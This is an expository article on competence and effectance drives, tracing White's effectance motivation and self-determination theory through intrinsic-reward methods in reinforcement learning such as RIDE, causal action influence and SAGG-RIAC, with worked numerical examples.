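# Competence and effectance drives in artificial agents

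## From White's effectance to rewards an agent gives itself

A competence drive is a motivation to become more effective at acting on one's surroundings, regardless of the current task. In 1959 the Harvard psychologist Robert White proposed that people and other mammals have such a drive alongside hunger, thirst and other bodily needs, and called it effectance motivation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and a designer normally has to write a new reward for each task. Researchers in artificial intelligence later took up White's idea because a program with a general reward for gaining control over its environment might learn useful abilities before anyone gave it a task.

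Nobody has found one obvious way to write down a reward for being more effective. "More effective" could mean making more things happen, succeeding more often at what one attempts, or having more options. An agent that maximises one of these may behave quite differently from one that maximises another. Much of the confusion goes back to the psychology, so we start there.

### White's argument

In the 1940s Clark Hull's theory dominated the experimental psychology of motivation. Hull held that a deficit in the body's tissues, such as a lack of food or water, puts an animal in an uncomfortable state, called a drive, that pushes it to act. When an action brings relief, the animal learns to repeat it the next time the drive returns. Deci and Ryan, in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), credit this tradition with many findings but also see a large gap in it, because curious exploration,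 the handling of objects and vigorous play have no apparent connection to reducing any drive.

Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys explored puzzle boxes without any reward, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* surveys other experiments on rats and monkeys, in which the reward was a chance to explore, look at, manipulate or hear something. Some psychologists responded by proposing new drives. Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate, and K. C. Montgomery proposed a drive to explore.

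White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, rejected that repair. A drive in Hull's sense is a disturbance that behaviour removes, as eating removes hunger. A monkey with a puzzle box has no shortage that the puzzle makes good, so its interest isn't a drive in that sense. White's stronger example is a baby learning to grasp objects and let go of them, who practises in a way that is "directed, selective, and persistent" (in a passage reproduced by CYC-Net, a network for child and youth care workers). Grasping can serve hunger only once the baby has almost perfected it, so hunger can't be what sustains the practice until then. Evolution may have favoured babies who practise because the skill is useful later, but that is compatible with White's view, which concerns what motivates the baby now.

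White defined competence as "an organism's capacity to interact effectively with its environment", a definition Şimşek later presented to students of reinforcement learning in *Intrinsically Motivated RL*. Effectance motivation is the drive that builds this capacity, and a feeling of efficacy satisfies that drive. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea further back, to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of behaviour connected simply to the pleasure of being a cause.

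*Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to two details of White's account that matter to anyone building the drive into a machine. First, the effect need not be intended. White wrote in 1963 that someone who is exploring cannot anticipate results, so the feeling of efficacy cannot depend on having achieved a particular one. Second, interest depends on novelty. It lasts while an action keeps producing what White called "difference-in-sameness" and subsides once a situation offers no new possibilities, as when a baby is content with a rattle for a while and then drops it.

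### From a drive to a need

In 1978 the developmental psychologist Susan Harter refined White's model by asking how the drive changes as children grow. She asked how failure, as well as success, affects the drive, how the pleasure of succeeding varies with the difficulty of the task, and how children come to give themselves the rewards that adults once gave them.

The idea reached most psychologists through self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1980s onwards. The theory holds that people have innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy (acting of one's own accord) and relatedness (connection to other people). Deci and Ryan name White as their most direct predecessor. They call these needs because people tend to flourish when all three are met, but not when any one is missing.

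In Deci and Ryan's account, people need competence but do not try to maximise it. Children, they write, "do not play to feel competent". Similarly, a man who loses himself in playing the piano in the evening would not enjoy it if he could not master the piece, but he plays for the music, not the sense of mastery. An artificial agent rewarded for competence is different, because training pushes its behaviour towards whatever raises the reward. The reward is closer to White's drive than to Deci and Ryan's need, and one should expect the agent to exploit loopholes in the definition of competence that a pianist would not look for.

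### Four meanings of competence

In a 2024 preprint, *Why Self-Determination Theory Needs Computational Modelling*, Sebastian Deterding and three colleagues found four meanings of "competence" in the key texts of self-determination theory: causing effects, using skills, performing well and growing in capacity. These need not occur together.

A toddler swings an arm, accidentally hits a drum, and it booms. Effectance requires only causing an effect like this one, so the toddler needs no aim or technique.

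An older child who can already keep a steady beat notices the drum, sits down and plays that beat. Deterding and his co-authors called this skill use, meaning recognising a chance to use a skill one has, or recognising that one is using it. The child learns nothing new and has no standard to meet.

Next week the child accompanies a song at school without a mistake, which is task performance. The term is ambiguous, because the child has performed well whether the drum part was demanding or had only one stroke per bar.

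At home the child tries a drum roll twenty times and fails every time, though the last few attempts come much closer than the first. The evening is a failure when measured by task performance, but the child's capacity grows more than it did at the concert. Growth also has two senses, since the child can strengthen a skill (a cleaner roll) or learn a new one (playing with brushes).

The preprint's published version, which appeared online in September 2025, drops skill use and keeps the other three meanings. The preprint's list of four is more convenient for sorting artificial agents, because reinforcement learning has a family of rewards that resemble skill use but little else on the list.

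Deterding and colleagues offer some evidence from video games that people experience the meanings separately. Players enjoy lavish sound and visual feedback whether or not they are playing well. They report high competence when success is assured and they have little to learn. Players of the notoriously hard "Soulslike" games describe gains in skill as motivating, even while their characters die over and over. This evidence is mostly self-reported, and Deterding and colleagues do not claim that each meaning has its own mental mechanism, since a single mechanism might produce several of them.

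Still, what a competence-seeker should do depends on how competence is defined, as Deterding and colleagues show with a small mathematical model of practice. To illustrate with invented scores between 0 and 1, suppose the child scores 1.0 on an easy rhythm at each of three attempts, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 on a hard one. If satisfaction equals the score, the easy rhythm is better every time, and the child should play it forever. If satisfaction equals the improvement since the previous attempt, the easy rhythm yields nothing, while the hard one yields 0.3 and then 0.2. The child should then stay with the hard rhythm until another rhythm offers larger gains.

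When asked afterwards, people report feeling more competent the less challenging the task was, yet when they choose freely, they often pick difficult tasks and persist through failure. Deterding and colleagues suspect that the standard questionnaires partly explain this difference, since most of the items are about performance and hardly any are about growth. They also cite a 2021 study of free task choice in an online game, in which the best-fitting model of players' choices combined performance, growth and the reduction of uncertainty. Humans may well be motivated by a mixture of these, and a designer of artificial agents has to decide what to include and in what amounts.

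### The terms of reinforcement learning

A robot arm holds a stick above four drum pads in a row. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means which pad the stick is over and which pad, if any, is sounding. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do, such as moving one pad to the left or right, or striking. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. After each action, the agent receives a single number called a *reward*. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time.

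Designers usually make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that follows the next action counts in full. If the arm has to make two moves before it can strike, the same reward counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The policy therefore comes to favour short routes.

If the designer supplies a reward of 1 whenever pad 3 sounds, the trained arm will play pad 3 and be useless for anything else. Goals remove this limitation. A *goal* is a variable that selects which reward function the agent is currently trying to maximise. When the variable is set to 2, the agent receives a reward of 1 for sounding pad 2 and nothing for the other pads. The policy receives the goal as an additional input, so one network can learn to play all four pads. A *skill* is the policy with that input held fixed.

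Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, treat any behaviour as a possible goal if it can be described as maximising some reward function. A goal can therefore be an ongoing activity, such as keeping a steady beat, as well as a state to reach. The reward hypothesis is the assumption that a single number, added up over time, can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. Most work on competence in artificial agents relies on this assumption.

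### Information in bits

Some rewards for competence measure how much of the outcome depends on the agent. They use *mutual information*, a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose the robot arm strikes one of its four pads at random, each with probability 1/4, and a listener in the next room tries to work out which. Before hearing the sound, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the pad. If the pads have four different pitches, the sound removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information between pad and sound is 2 bits.

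Suppose instead that pads 3 and 4 sound alike. Half of the strikes still leave no doubt. The other half leave the listener with an even choice between two pads, which is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. In symbols, for a choice X and an outcome Y,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before the outcome is known, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 2 bits equal to about 1.39 nats.

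Suppose a faulty amplifier plays a random pitch whichever pad the arm hits. The arm still causes changes in sound, but the mutual information is zero because the pitch does not depend on which pad it hits. The measure therefore distinguishes having control from merely causing change. It also does not depend on what the outcomes are, so the total would still be 2 bits if a fire alarm replaced the fourth pitch.

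### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

The reward for playing pad 3 is an *extrinsic reward*, a training signal that a designer attaches to a particular task. An *intrinsic reward* is a training signal computed from the agent's own experience or learning, without reference to an assigned task. People often confuse this distinction with the one between rewards that arise inside the agent and rewards that come from outside it.

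In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework to distinguish internal from intrinsic motivation. If the child works to avoid punishment, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child works because good marks might lead to a dream job, the motivation is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. The motivation is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the homework itself. Similarly, a robot that monitors its own battery and rewards itself for recharging has an internal reward but not an intrinsic one, because the reward concerns one particular need, much as hunger does.

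Oudeyer and Kaplan turn to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne for a test that a programmer can apply. On their reading, an intrinsic reward depends on comparisons between pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what happened, and not on what the information is about. A reward for surprise is therefore intrinsic whatever the agent is surprised by, but a reward for finding energy is not, because the designer has to know which sensor measures the energy level.

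*What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007) first set out a scheme that sorts intrinsic rewards by what the agent compares. *Knowledge-based* signals depend on how well the agent predicts the world, while *competence-based* signals depend on how closely its results match the goals it set itself. The scheme also allows for signals that depend only on relationships among current sensations, such as how closely sight and sound coincide, but these involve neither learning nor goals and have little bearing on competence.

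Prediction and control do not always occur together. An agent might predict perfectly when rain will hit a drum left outdoors but be unable to start or stop it. Conversely, the robot arm can learn by trial and error to hit pad 2 every time without explicitly predicting the sound. A curious agent may therefore spend its time watching the rain, while a competence-seeking agent spends its time hitting the pads.

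The line between knowledge and competence is not always clear. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify empowerment, the most information an agent could pass through its actions to its own later perceptions, as a knowledge-based measure because its formula compares probability distributions and contains no goal. But empowerment measures how much difference the agent's actions can make, which seems much closer to White's competence than to prediction.

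### An early attempt, in 2004

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already formalised a form of curiosity in 1991, as a reward for improvement in an agent's predictions. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) aimed for competence. They started from the idea that animals learn during play much of what they later need for practical problems, and they wanted an agent to build up reusable skills in the same way. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Stout, Konidaris and Barto describe the aim as broad competence in an environment, without a particular task in mind.

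Certain events in the agent's world, such as a light turning on or a bell ringing, counted as "salient". The first time the agent encountered a salient event, it added a skill for making that event happen again. It kept a running estimate of how reliably and quickly the skill produced the event. Each time the event occurred, the intrinsic reward was proportional to 1 minus that estimate. With a constant of 1, the agent earns 0.8 for ringing the bell when the estimate is 0.2. After much practice, the estimate might be 0.95 and the reward only 0.05. Other events are then worth more, and the agent moves on, much as White's baby tires of the rattle.

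The design shows how hard it is to create a reward that doesn't rely on the designer's knowledge. Barto and colleagues chose the salient events by hand and left the question of what makes an event salient to later work. By the test that Oudeyer and Kaplan took from Berlyne, the reward was not purely intrinsic, because it depended on someone knowing what a bell is. The agent also received no reward for having more skills. As Lintunen and colleagues observe, its collection of skills grew automatically whenever a salient event occurred.

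Researchers disagree about what kind of reward this was. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify it as a reward for novelty, and therefore as knowledge-based, because it consists of a prediction error. Lintunen and colleagues match it to capacity growth. The estimate in the formula shrinks with every extra step between the agent and the event, so the agent gets more reward by finding shorter routes, which strengthens the skill. Both descriptions fit the formula. Oudeyer and Kaplan reported in 2008 that hardly anyone had tried rewards that depend directly on success at self-chosen goals.

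### From meanings to rewards

Many people have tried them since, and Lintunen and colleagues have matched the results to the four meanings of competence.

| Meaning of competence | The child and the drum | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Causing effects | An accidental blow makes the drum boom | A reward for changes that the agent's own actions bring about, which shrinks as the resulting states become familiar |
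| Using skills | The child plays a beat it already knows | Rewards for skills that a classifier can tell apart by their results; rewards for skills that give control from the current state |
| Performing well | The song goes off without a mistake | A reward for coming close to a self-chosen goal, often with a preference for goals of suitable difficulty |
| Growing in capacity | The twentieth drum roll is better than the first | Competence progress, the recent change in how well the agent achieves goals of a given kind; rewards that keep many different skills in use |

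The rows overlap, and Lintunen and colleagues find that progress-based rewards fit three of them. Such a reward identifies good occasions to practise a skill, steers the agent towards tasks of the right difficulty, and reinforces improvement. Causing effects, performing well at an intended task and widening one's range of skills look formally distinct, and it is an open question whether one word should cover them all. The formulas also show requirements that the verbal theory leaves out. An agent cannot reward itself for causing effects unless it can distinguish the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway, and it cannot assess its range of skills unless it can tell those skills apart.

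Empowerment fits poorly in the table because all four meanings concern something the agent observes: an effect, a skill in use, a success or an improvement. Lintunen and colleagues place empowerment under skill use, based on a system that favours the skills that have given it the most control from a particular starting point. But White defined competence as a capacity, which an agent can have without exercising it. Even before it has played a note, the robot arm resting above four working pads has 2 bits of control over the next sound if it can reach any of them in time.

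## Rewarding an agent for changing its surroundings

The most literal way to build effectance into a machine is to reward it whenever its action changes something. Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed such a reward in *RIDE* (2020) to make agents explore, and Lintunen and colleagues later used it as their example of a formula for effectance.

RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, compares the situation before an action with the situation after it. A neural network φ turns each state into a list of numbers, called its representation or its features. The reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

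r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖₂ / √N(s′).

The top line is the straight-line distance between the two lists. N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode, counting from 1. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of time.

Suppose opening a door moves the representation by a distance of 1. The first opening earns 1/√1 = 1. If the agent keeps shutting the door and opening it again from the same spot, the hundredth opening earns 1/√100 = 0.1. The hundred openings earn about 18.6 in total, whereas opening a hundred different doors would earn 100.

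The visit count is essential. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed it, the trained agent moved back and forth between two states whose representations were far apart. In a twelve-room maze, it saw at most ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 under the full reward. The count also failed on its own, since agents rewarded only for rarely visited states solved none of the tasks.

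The count also restores White's requirement of novelty, which Lintunen and colleagues find missing from recent texts in self-determination theory. Like the baby's interest in the rattle, RIDE's reward for opening the door shrinks with repetition, even though the door opens just as wide each time. But the count resets with each new episode, so the reward returns to its full size even after the agent has opened thousands of doors in training, whereas one would expect the baby to remember the rattle. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider the lasting reward an advantage, because rewards for prediction errors fade as the agent learns to predict, which can leave it without guidance halfway through a maze.

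The main RIDE experiments used MiniGrid, a simple grid world of rooms, doors and keys that generates a new maze for every episode. After training on seven-room mazes, agents received an average RIDE reward of 0.0490 for opening a door, 0.0181 for moving forward and 0.0071 for turning. A reward for prediction errors was almost the same for all three actions (0.0055, 0.0056 and 0.0052). Without any task reward, RIDE agents explored all ten rooms of newly generated mazes, while agents using the best of three other rewards got only as far as the fourth.

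Such results depend on the environment. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a simple world in which agents that maximise several standard intrinsic rewards, including one based on visit counts, miss available experience that would be more informative.

### Features that track what the agent controls

A camera image changes a lot when a cloud crosses the sun and hardly at all when a key turns in a lock, so an agent rewarded for change in raw observations would earn more from the cloud than from turning the key. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this kind of reward in MiniGrid, and the agent solved none of the tasks.

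Their remedy, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues had introduced in 2017, is an inverse model, a network that receives the representations of two consecutive states and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both φ and the inverse model to improve these predictions. To distinguish "open the door" from "turn left", the representation has to record whether the door is open and which way the agent faces. The clouds look the same whichever action the agent takes, so nothing in the training pushes φ to encode them.

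RIDE also trains a forward model, which predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. A forward model alone would predict perfectly if φ gave every state the same representation. The inverse model prevents this because it cannot recover an action from two identical representations. RIDE does not use the intrinsic reward to train φ, because the agent could then raise its reward by spreading its representations further apart without changing anything in the world.

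Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, checked what such training retains, using images of coloured dots on a white canvas. In one version, where the agent could move one dot while another wandered at random, the representation had room for 64 numbers but varied along only two main directions. This matches the two coordinates of the dot the agent controlled. With two independently controlled dots, it varied along four.

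Inverse models can also lose information that matters. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives an example with six states, which can be pictured as rooms in a ring. Suppose φ gives opposite rooms the same representation, so that room 1 looks like room 4, room 2 like room 5 and room 3 like room 6. An agent that walks halfway round the ring then ends with the same features it started with. Going from 1 to 2 looks the same as going from 4 to 5, but both are clockwise steps, so the inverse model still predicts every action correctly. A forward model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a clockwise step from a merged pair always leads to the same next pair.

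An obvious fix is to show the inverse model two states that are several steps apart and have it predict the first action. But this can bring things the agent doesn't control back into the representation. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a case where the model doesn't know exactly how many steps have passed. Going left reaches a certain room in one step, and going right reaches it in two. If there were a clock on the wall, it would reveal which way the agent went, so the model would learn to represent the clock even though the agent cannot affect it.

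Even a perfect filter would remove some useful information. A driver who cannot control a traffic light, or predict when it will change, still needs to look at it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) argues that methods that remove irrelevant distractions also remove such features. This is less of a problem for RIDE than for a robot that plans with the filtered representation, because RIDE uses φ only to calculate the reward and its policy learns its own representation. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses an inverse model to sort the representation into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports more robust results than the standard method.

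### Telling who caused the change

RIDE solves only part of the attribution problem, which is to separate an agent's own effects from other changes. Its inverse model filters out things that the agent never affects, but the representation keeps a door because the agent can affect it. If a draught slams the door while the agent is turning round, RIDE still rewards the agent for the door's movement.

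Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE with a ball that switched to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. The ball distracted agents rewarded for prediction errors, while agents trained with RIDE coped. But the agent caused the colour changes, even though it couldn't choose the colour, so the test provides little evidence about attribution.

Correlations in past data cannot establish what an agent controls. If a robot dances whenever music plays, in a room where the lights flash to the same music, someone with only a recording might conclude that the robot controls the lights. If its arm is loosely jointed, the lights may even track its commands more closely than the arm does. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proves that this can happen when mutual information is the measure. Its solution is for the agent to experiment by acting at random,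 which changes how the arm moves but not how the lights flash.

Their procedure collects 80 runs under a default behaviour and 80 under random actions, each 200 steps long, and tests whether each sensor reading fluctuates by a different amount between the two sets. The agent then learns its task using only the readings that do. On a simulated reaching task with the hardest distractors, it scored 907. An agent that received every reading scored 8, one whose readings were selected by mutual information scored 13, and one that was told the correct readings scored 925. The procedure matched the agent that was told the correct readings in 11 of 12 settings. However, it produces a fixed list of what the agent can affect at all. The door would be on that list, so the agent would still be rewarded when a draught moved it.

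Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether the agent has influence at a particular moment. People would usually ask what would have happened without the action. Seitzer and colleagues see two difficulties with this. One has to know what normally happens, and the agent may have no action that amounts to staying out of it. (A hovering drone that cuts its motors has certainly done something.) They therefore compare the possible actions with one another. Their measure, causal action influence, is

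C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s),

the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ of a chosen object, given the current situation s.

Suppose a robot arm chooses at random among four movements, and only one of them would push a box. Before the arm chooses, the box has a 1/4 chance of moving, so the push contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each of the other three movements leaves the box still, an outcome with a 3/4 chance, and contributes log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. The score is the average over the four movements, 0.81 bits. If the box is out of reach, the score is 0. It is also 0 if the box is riding on a rotating table, because the box travels the same way whatever the arm does. In practice, a neural network predicts the object's next position for each of 64 randomly sampled actions, and the score measures how much these predictions differ from their average.

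The score depends on the situation and not on the action taken, so an arm beside the box gets as much credit for pulling away as for pushing. Seitzer and colleagues accept this. By their test, pulling away is also a cause of where the box ends up, since another movement would have put it somewhere else.

They gave a simulated arm this score as its only reward, and within 2,000 episodes it learned to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air. That makes sense given the formula, because the position of a held object depends on almost every movement of the arm. When they added the score to a task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it. (The score is also a lower bound on empowerment over a single step, the subject of a later section.)

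A direct successor, *CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), trained a four-legged robot to push boxes with its body. The robot earned a reward for getting the box to a target, a bonus for causal influence over the box, and a penalty for abrupt changes of speed. After training in simulation, a real Unitree Go2 pushed a 5.5-kilogram box around an obstacle without further training, though it needed a motion-capture system to track where everything was.

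The designers supplied a good deal of this competence. They chose the box as the object that mattered, and this choice may explain much of the success. A rival novelty reward produced aimless wandering when it covered the whole scene, but did fairly well once Yuan and colleagues restricted it to the box. They also built in a rule that a box moves when a nearby robot walks towards it, and the robot learned only the corrections to that rule. A version that learned all the physics from experience did poorly on an open floor and failed when walls were in the way.

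The comparison with doing nothing returned in 2026, once video models could predict what a scene would look like without the robot's action. *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts one future with a proposed action and one without it, scores both, and subtracts the score without the action from the score with it. With invented scores, if the future would score 0.9 without the action and 0.7 with it, the action gets −0.2, although the outcome still looks good. If the scores are 0.2 without it and 0.3 with it, the action gets +0.1. This assigns credit to a single action, which causal action influence cannot do. The resulting robot policy succeeded on 74.2% of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 71.5% for the best of the other methods. The scores measure progress on an assigned task, so this is an extrinsic reward, but the same subtraction could in principle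 apply to the size of a change.

### Change without mastery

Even with perfect attribution, this would not be a reward for mastery, because an agent can cause changes it cannot control. Suppose a robot sweeps its arm along a shelf of crockery. The change is large and caused entirely by the robot, and each sweep leaves a different arrangement of fragments, so RIDE counts every result as a first visit. Placing a cup neatly on its saucer changes much less, and the second time in an episode it earns only 71% of the original reward. RIDE therefore gives less reward for repetition, even though White's baby learned to grasp by repeating its actions.

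Some skill emerges as a by-product. RIDE agents became good at getting through doors, but a single command opens a door in MiniGrid, so there is little technique to learn. When an action can go slightly wrong, RIDE has no intended outcome to compare the result with, so it may reward a clumsy attempt more than a precise one. Causal action influence is less likely to reward accidents, but it rewards the arm for being in a position to move the object, so the arm can keep collecting reward by holding the object forever without putting it anywhere in particular.

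Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognised that their agent might seek out undesirable changes. They tested it in a room of moving obstacles, where chasing the obstacles brings a large intrinsic reward but a collision brings a 1-point penalty and ends the episode. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles. This is only mildly reassuring, since a designer had already decided that collisions were bad and penalised them. Raileanu and Rocktäschel left a method for distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work.

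Rewarding activity has mixed results even when the agent breaks nothing. *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026) describes an agent that explores 3D scenes to gather evidence for its answers. A reward of 0.05 per interaction raised the average number of interactions per episode from between 5 and 6 to nearly 10. Accuracy improved on three unfamiliar benchmarks, but fell by 0.3% to 2.3% on the kinds of problem the agent had trained on.

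To tell skill from luck, an agent has to choose an outcome before it acts and then see how often it succeeds.

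## Rewarding progress on goals the agent sets itself

An agent that chooses its own goals also needs a rule for what to attempt next. If it prefers goals it achieves, it will stay with easy ones, and if it prefers goals it fails at, it will waste time on impossible ones. Rewarding *competence progress*, the recent change in the agent's results on a goal, avoids both problems because this change is close to zero for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it cannot reach.

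The agent usually uses competence progress to choose what to practise, and a more ordinary signal to learn how to move. Once it has chosen a target, for example, it might learn the movements from a reward of 1 for touching the target. The reward for progress goes to the part of the system that chose the target.

### How SAGG-RIAC chooses a goal

*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) described SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), a system that chooses a robot's goals by competence progress. An earlier system, RIAC, explored movements instead, favouring those whose results it was learning to predict. A robot that explores movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. The difference is large for an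 arm with 15 joints, which can reach the same spot in countless postures.

Suppose the goals are points on a table. The robot picks a point y_g and moves its hand towards it, using what it learned from earlier attempts. If the hand stops getting closer, the robot makes small random movements to find out how its joints behave in that posture, and then tries again. The attempt ends when the hand arrives or time runs out, with the hand at some point y_f. The robot scores its competence as

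C = −‖y_g − y_f‖²,

which is minus the squared distance between the goal and the final position. A perfect attempt scores 0, as does a miss within a small tolerance, and worse attempts score further below 0. In their experiments Baranes and Oudeyer used a variant that divides the remaining distance by the starting distance, so a score of −0.5 means the hand still had half the way to go.

The system divides the table into regions. In each region it looks at the most recent ζ attempts, splits them into an older and a newer half, and computes

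interest = |sum of older scores − sum of newer scores| / ζ.

It then picks region n with probability

P_n = (interest_n − smallest interest) / Σ_i (interest_i − smallest interest).

The robot typically chooses 70% of its goals by using this formula to pick a region and then picking a random point inside it. Another 20% are random points anywhere on the table. For the remaining 10%, it picks a region by interest and then a goal close to the one it performed worst on in that region.

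At first the whole table is one region. When a region contains a set number of goals (50 in the main arm experiment), the system tries several random ways to split it in two. It keeps the split with the largest product of (goals on one side) × (goals on the other side) × (difference in interest). The borders therefore tend to fall where the robot's rate of progress changes.

Here is an invented example with three regions and a window of four attempts.

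| Region | Last four scores, oldest first | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Unreachable | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Improving | −0.9, −0.8, −0.5, −0.4 | 0.2 |

In the improving region, the older scores add up to −1.7 and the newer ones to −0.9. The difference is 0.8, and dividing it by 4 gives an interest of 0.2. The smallest interest is 0, so the improving region's probability is 0.2/0.2 = 1. This region therefore gets all the goals that depend on interest, which are 80% of the total. If the three regions are equally large, the random goals bring its share to about 87%, and each of the others gets about 7%.

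Subtracting the smallest interest leaves the slowest-improving region with only random goals, even when the robot is making progress there. For example, if all three regions are improving, with interests of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The absolute value in the formula makes the robot return to skills it is losing. Suppose a motor wears out and the scores in the mastered region become 0, 0, −0.3 and −0.5. The older half adds up to 0 and the newer half to −0.8, so the interest is 0.2 again, and the region gets as much practice as the improving one. If the formula counted only gains, the decline would not lead the robot to practice there.

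### An arm, a quadruped and a fishing rod

Baranes and Oudeyer first tested the system on a simulated arm with 15 joints. The system could choose goals in an area more than nine times as large as the area the arm could reach, and it had to discover the limits of that reach. Over 30,000 small movements, it came to set most of its goals within reach, starting near the arm's resting position and working outwards.

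For a while early on, though, the system aimed almost entirely at places the arm could not reach. Some large regions contained a small reachable area where the arm had already done well, so their average scores started high. As the arm tried goals in the rest of these regions, the averages fell. The system measured interest by the absolute value of the change, so it treated a falling average as interesting. Baranes and Oudeyer consider this phase useful because it led the system to separate reachable from unreachable space.

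Baranes and Oudeyer then compared SAGG-RIAC with three alternatives: random goals, random movements, and the older RIAC method applied to movements. They ran each method 15 times and tested it on 100 reachable positions. When nearly every goal was reachable, the two methods that set goals beat the two that explored movements, and choosing goals by progress beat choosing them at random. When the goal space was 100 times as large as the reachable space, only SAGG-RIAC learned efficiently. At 400 and 900 times, it did worse than random movements because it rarely found a goal it could make progress on. They concluded that a person still has to set rough limits on the goals.

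Much of the benefit came from having goals at all. Arms with 15 or 30 joints learned more from random goals than from random movements. With 7 joints, random goals did worse than random movements for most of training because so many of the goals were out of reach, but SAGG-RIAC still had the lowest errors.

A physical arm with 8 joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by 20% on average, found the limits of its reach after 57 goals.

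The second robot was a simulated quadruped. Twenty-four numbers determined how its legs would swing for a short time, and a goal was a final position and heading. The goal space was more than 25 times as large as the region the robot could reach. After 10,000 trials, robots that explored movements had reached about 5 units forwards or backwards and 2.5 units sideways. SAGG-RIAC almost doubled the range forwards and backwards and reached up to 7.5 units sideways, whereas random goals extended the range only slightly. Here, using progress to choose goals was clearly better than choosing them at random, because it led the robot to places it would seldom have reached by chance.

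The third was a simulated arm that cast a fishing line, with goals for where the float should land. Because the line is flexible, small changes in the movement can greatly change where the float lands. Over ten runs, SAGG-RIAC became significantly more accurate than random casting after 1,000 casts that hit the water. Its errors rose slightly after 6,000, when it discovered new ways to reach places it had already mastered and temporarily confused them with the old ones. Baranes and Oudeyer did not report results for random goals on this task, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from choosing goals by progress and how much from having goals at all.

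### Eight targets and thirteen signals

There are many ways to turn competence into a reward. Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013), in *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, compared thirteen signals and random choice on the same simulated two-joint arm with eight round targets. A simple learner needed fewer than 2,000 trials for each of the two easy targets and more than 20,000 for each of the two hard ones. The arm could not reach the other four.

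Each target had its own small neural network, called an expert, which earned a reward of 1 for touching that target. At the start of every trial, a selector chose one expert to control the arm for up to 20 steps. Only the selector's reward differed between versions. For each signal that needed a separate predictor, Santucci and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times at each of nine learning rates, for up to 400,000 trials. They counted how many trials it took for average performance on the four reachable targets to reach 95%.

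Most of the signals came from a predictor's errors. The knowledge-based predictor forecast the arm's next state. The competence-based predictors forecast only whether the arm would touch the chosen target, and they differed in the information they used. Some learned by the *temporal-difference* method, which adjusts each forecast towards the one that follows it. The table shows the results when the selector's reward was the error itself.

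| What the predictor forecasts | What it knows besides the target's identity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's next state | Posture and planned movement | 91% after 400,000 trials |
| Success | Posture and planned movement | Never averaged 95% |
| Success | Posture | Never averaged 95% |
| Success, by temporal differences | Posture, with or without planned movement | 95%, but later than the version below |
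| Success | Nothing | 95% after about 130,000 trials |
| No predictor, random choice | – | 93% after 400,000 trials |

The knowledge-based signal did slightly worse than random choice. All eight experts, including the four that could never touch their targets, moved the arm into states that the general predictor predicted poorly. The selector therefore chose among them almost at random, and the experts for the two hard targets got too little practice.

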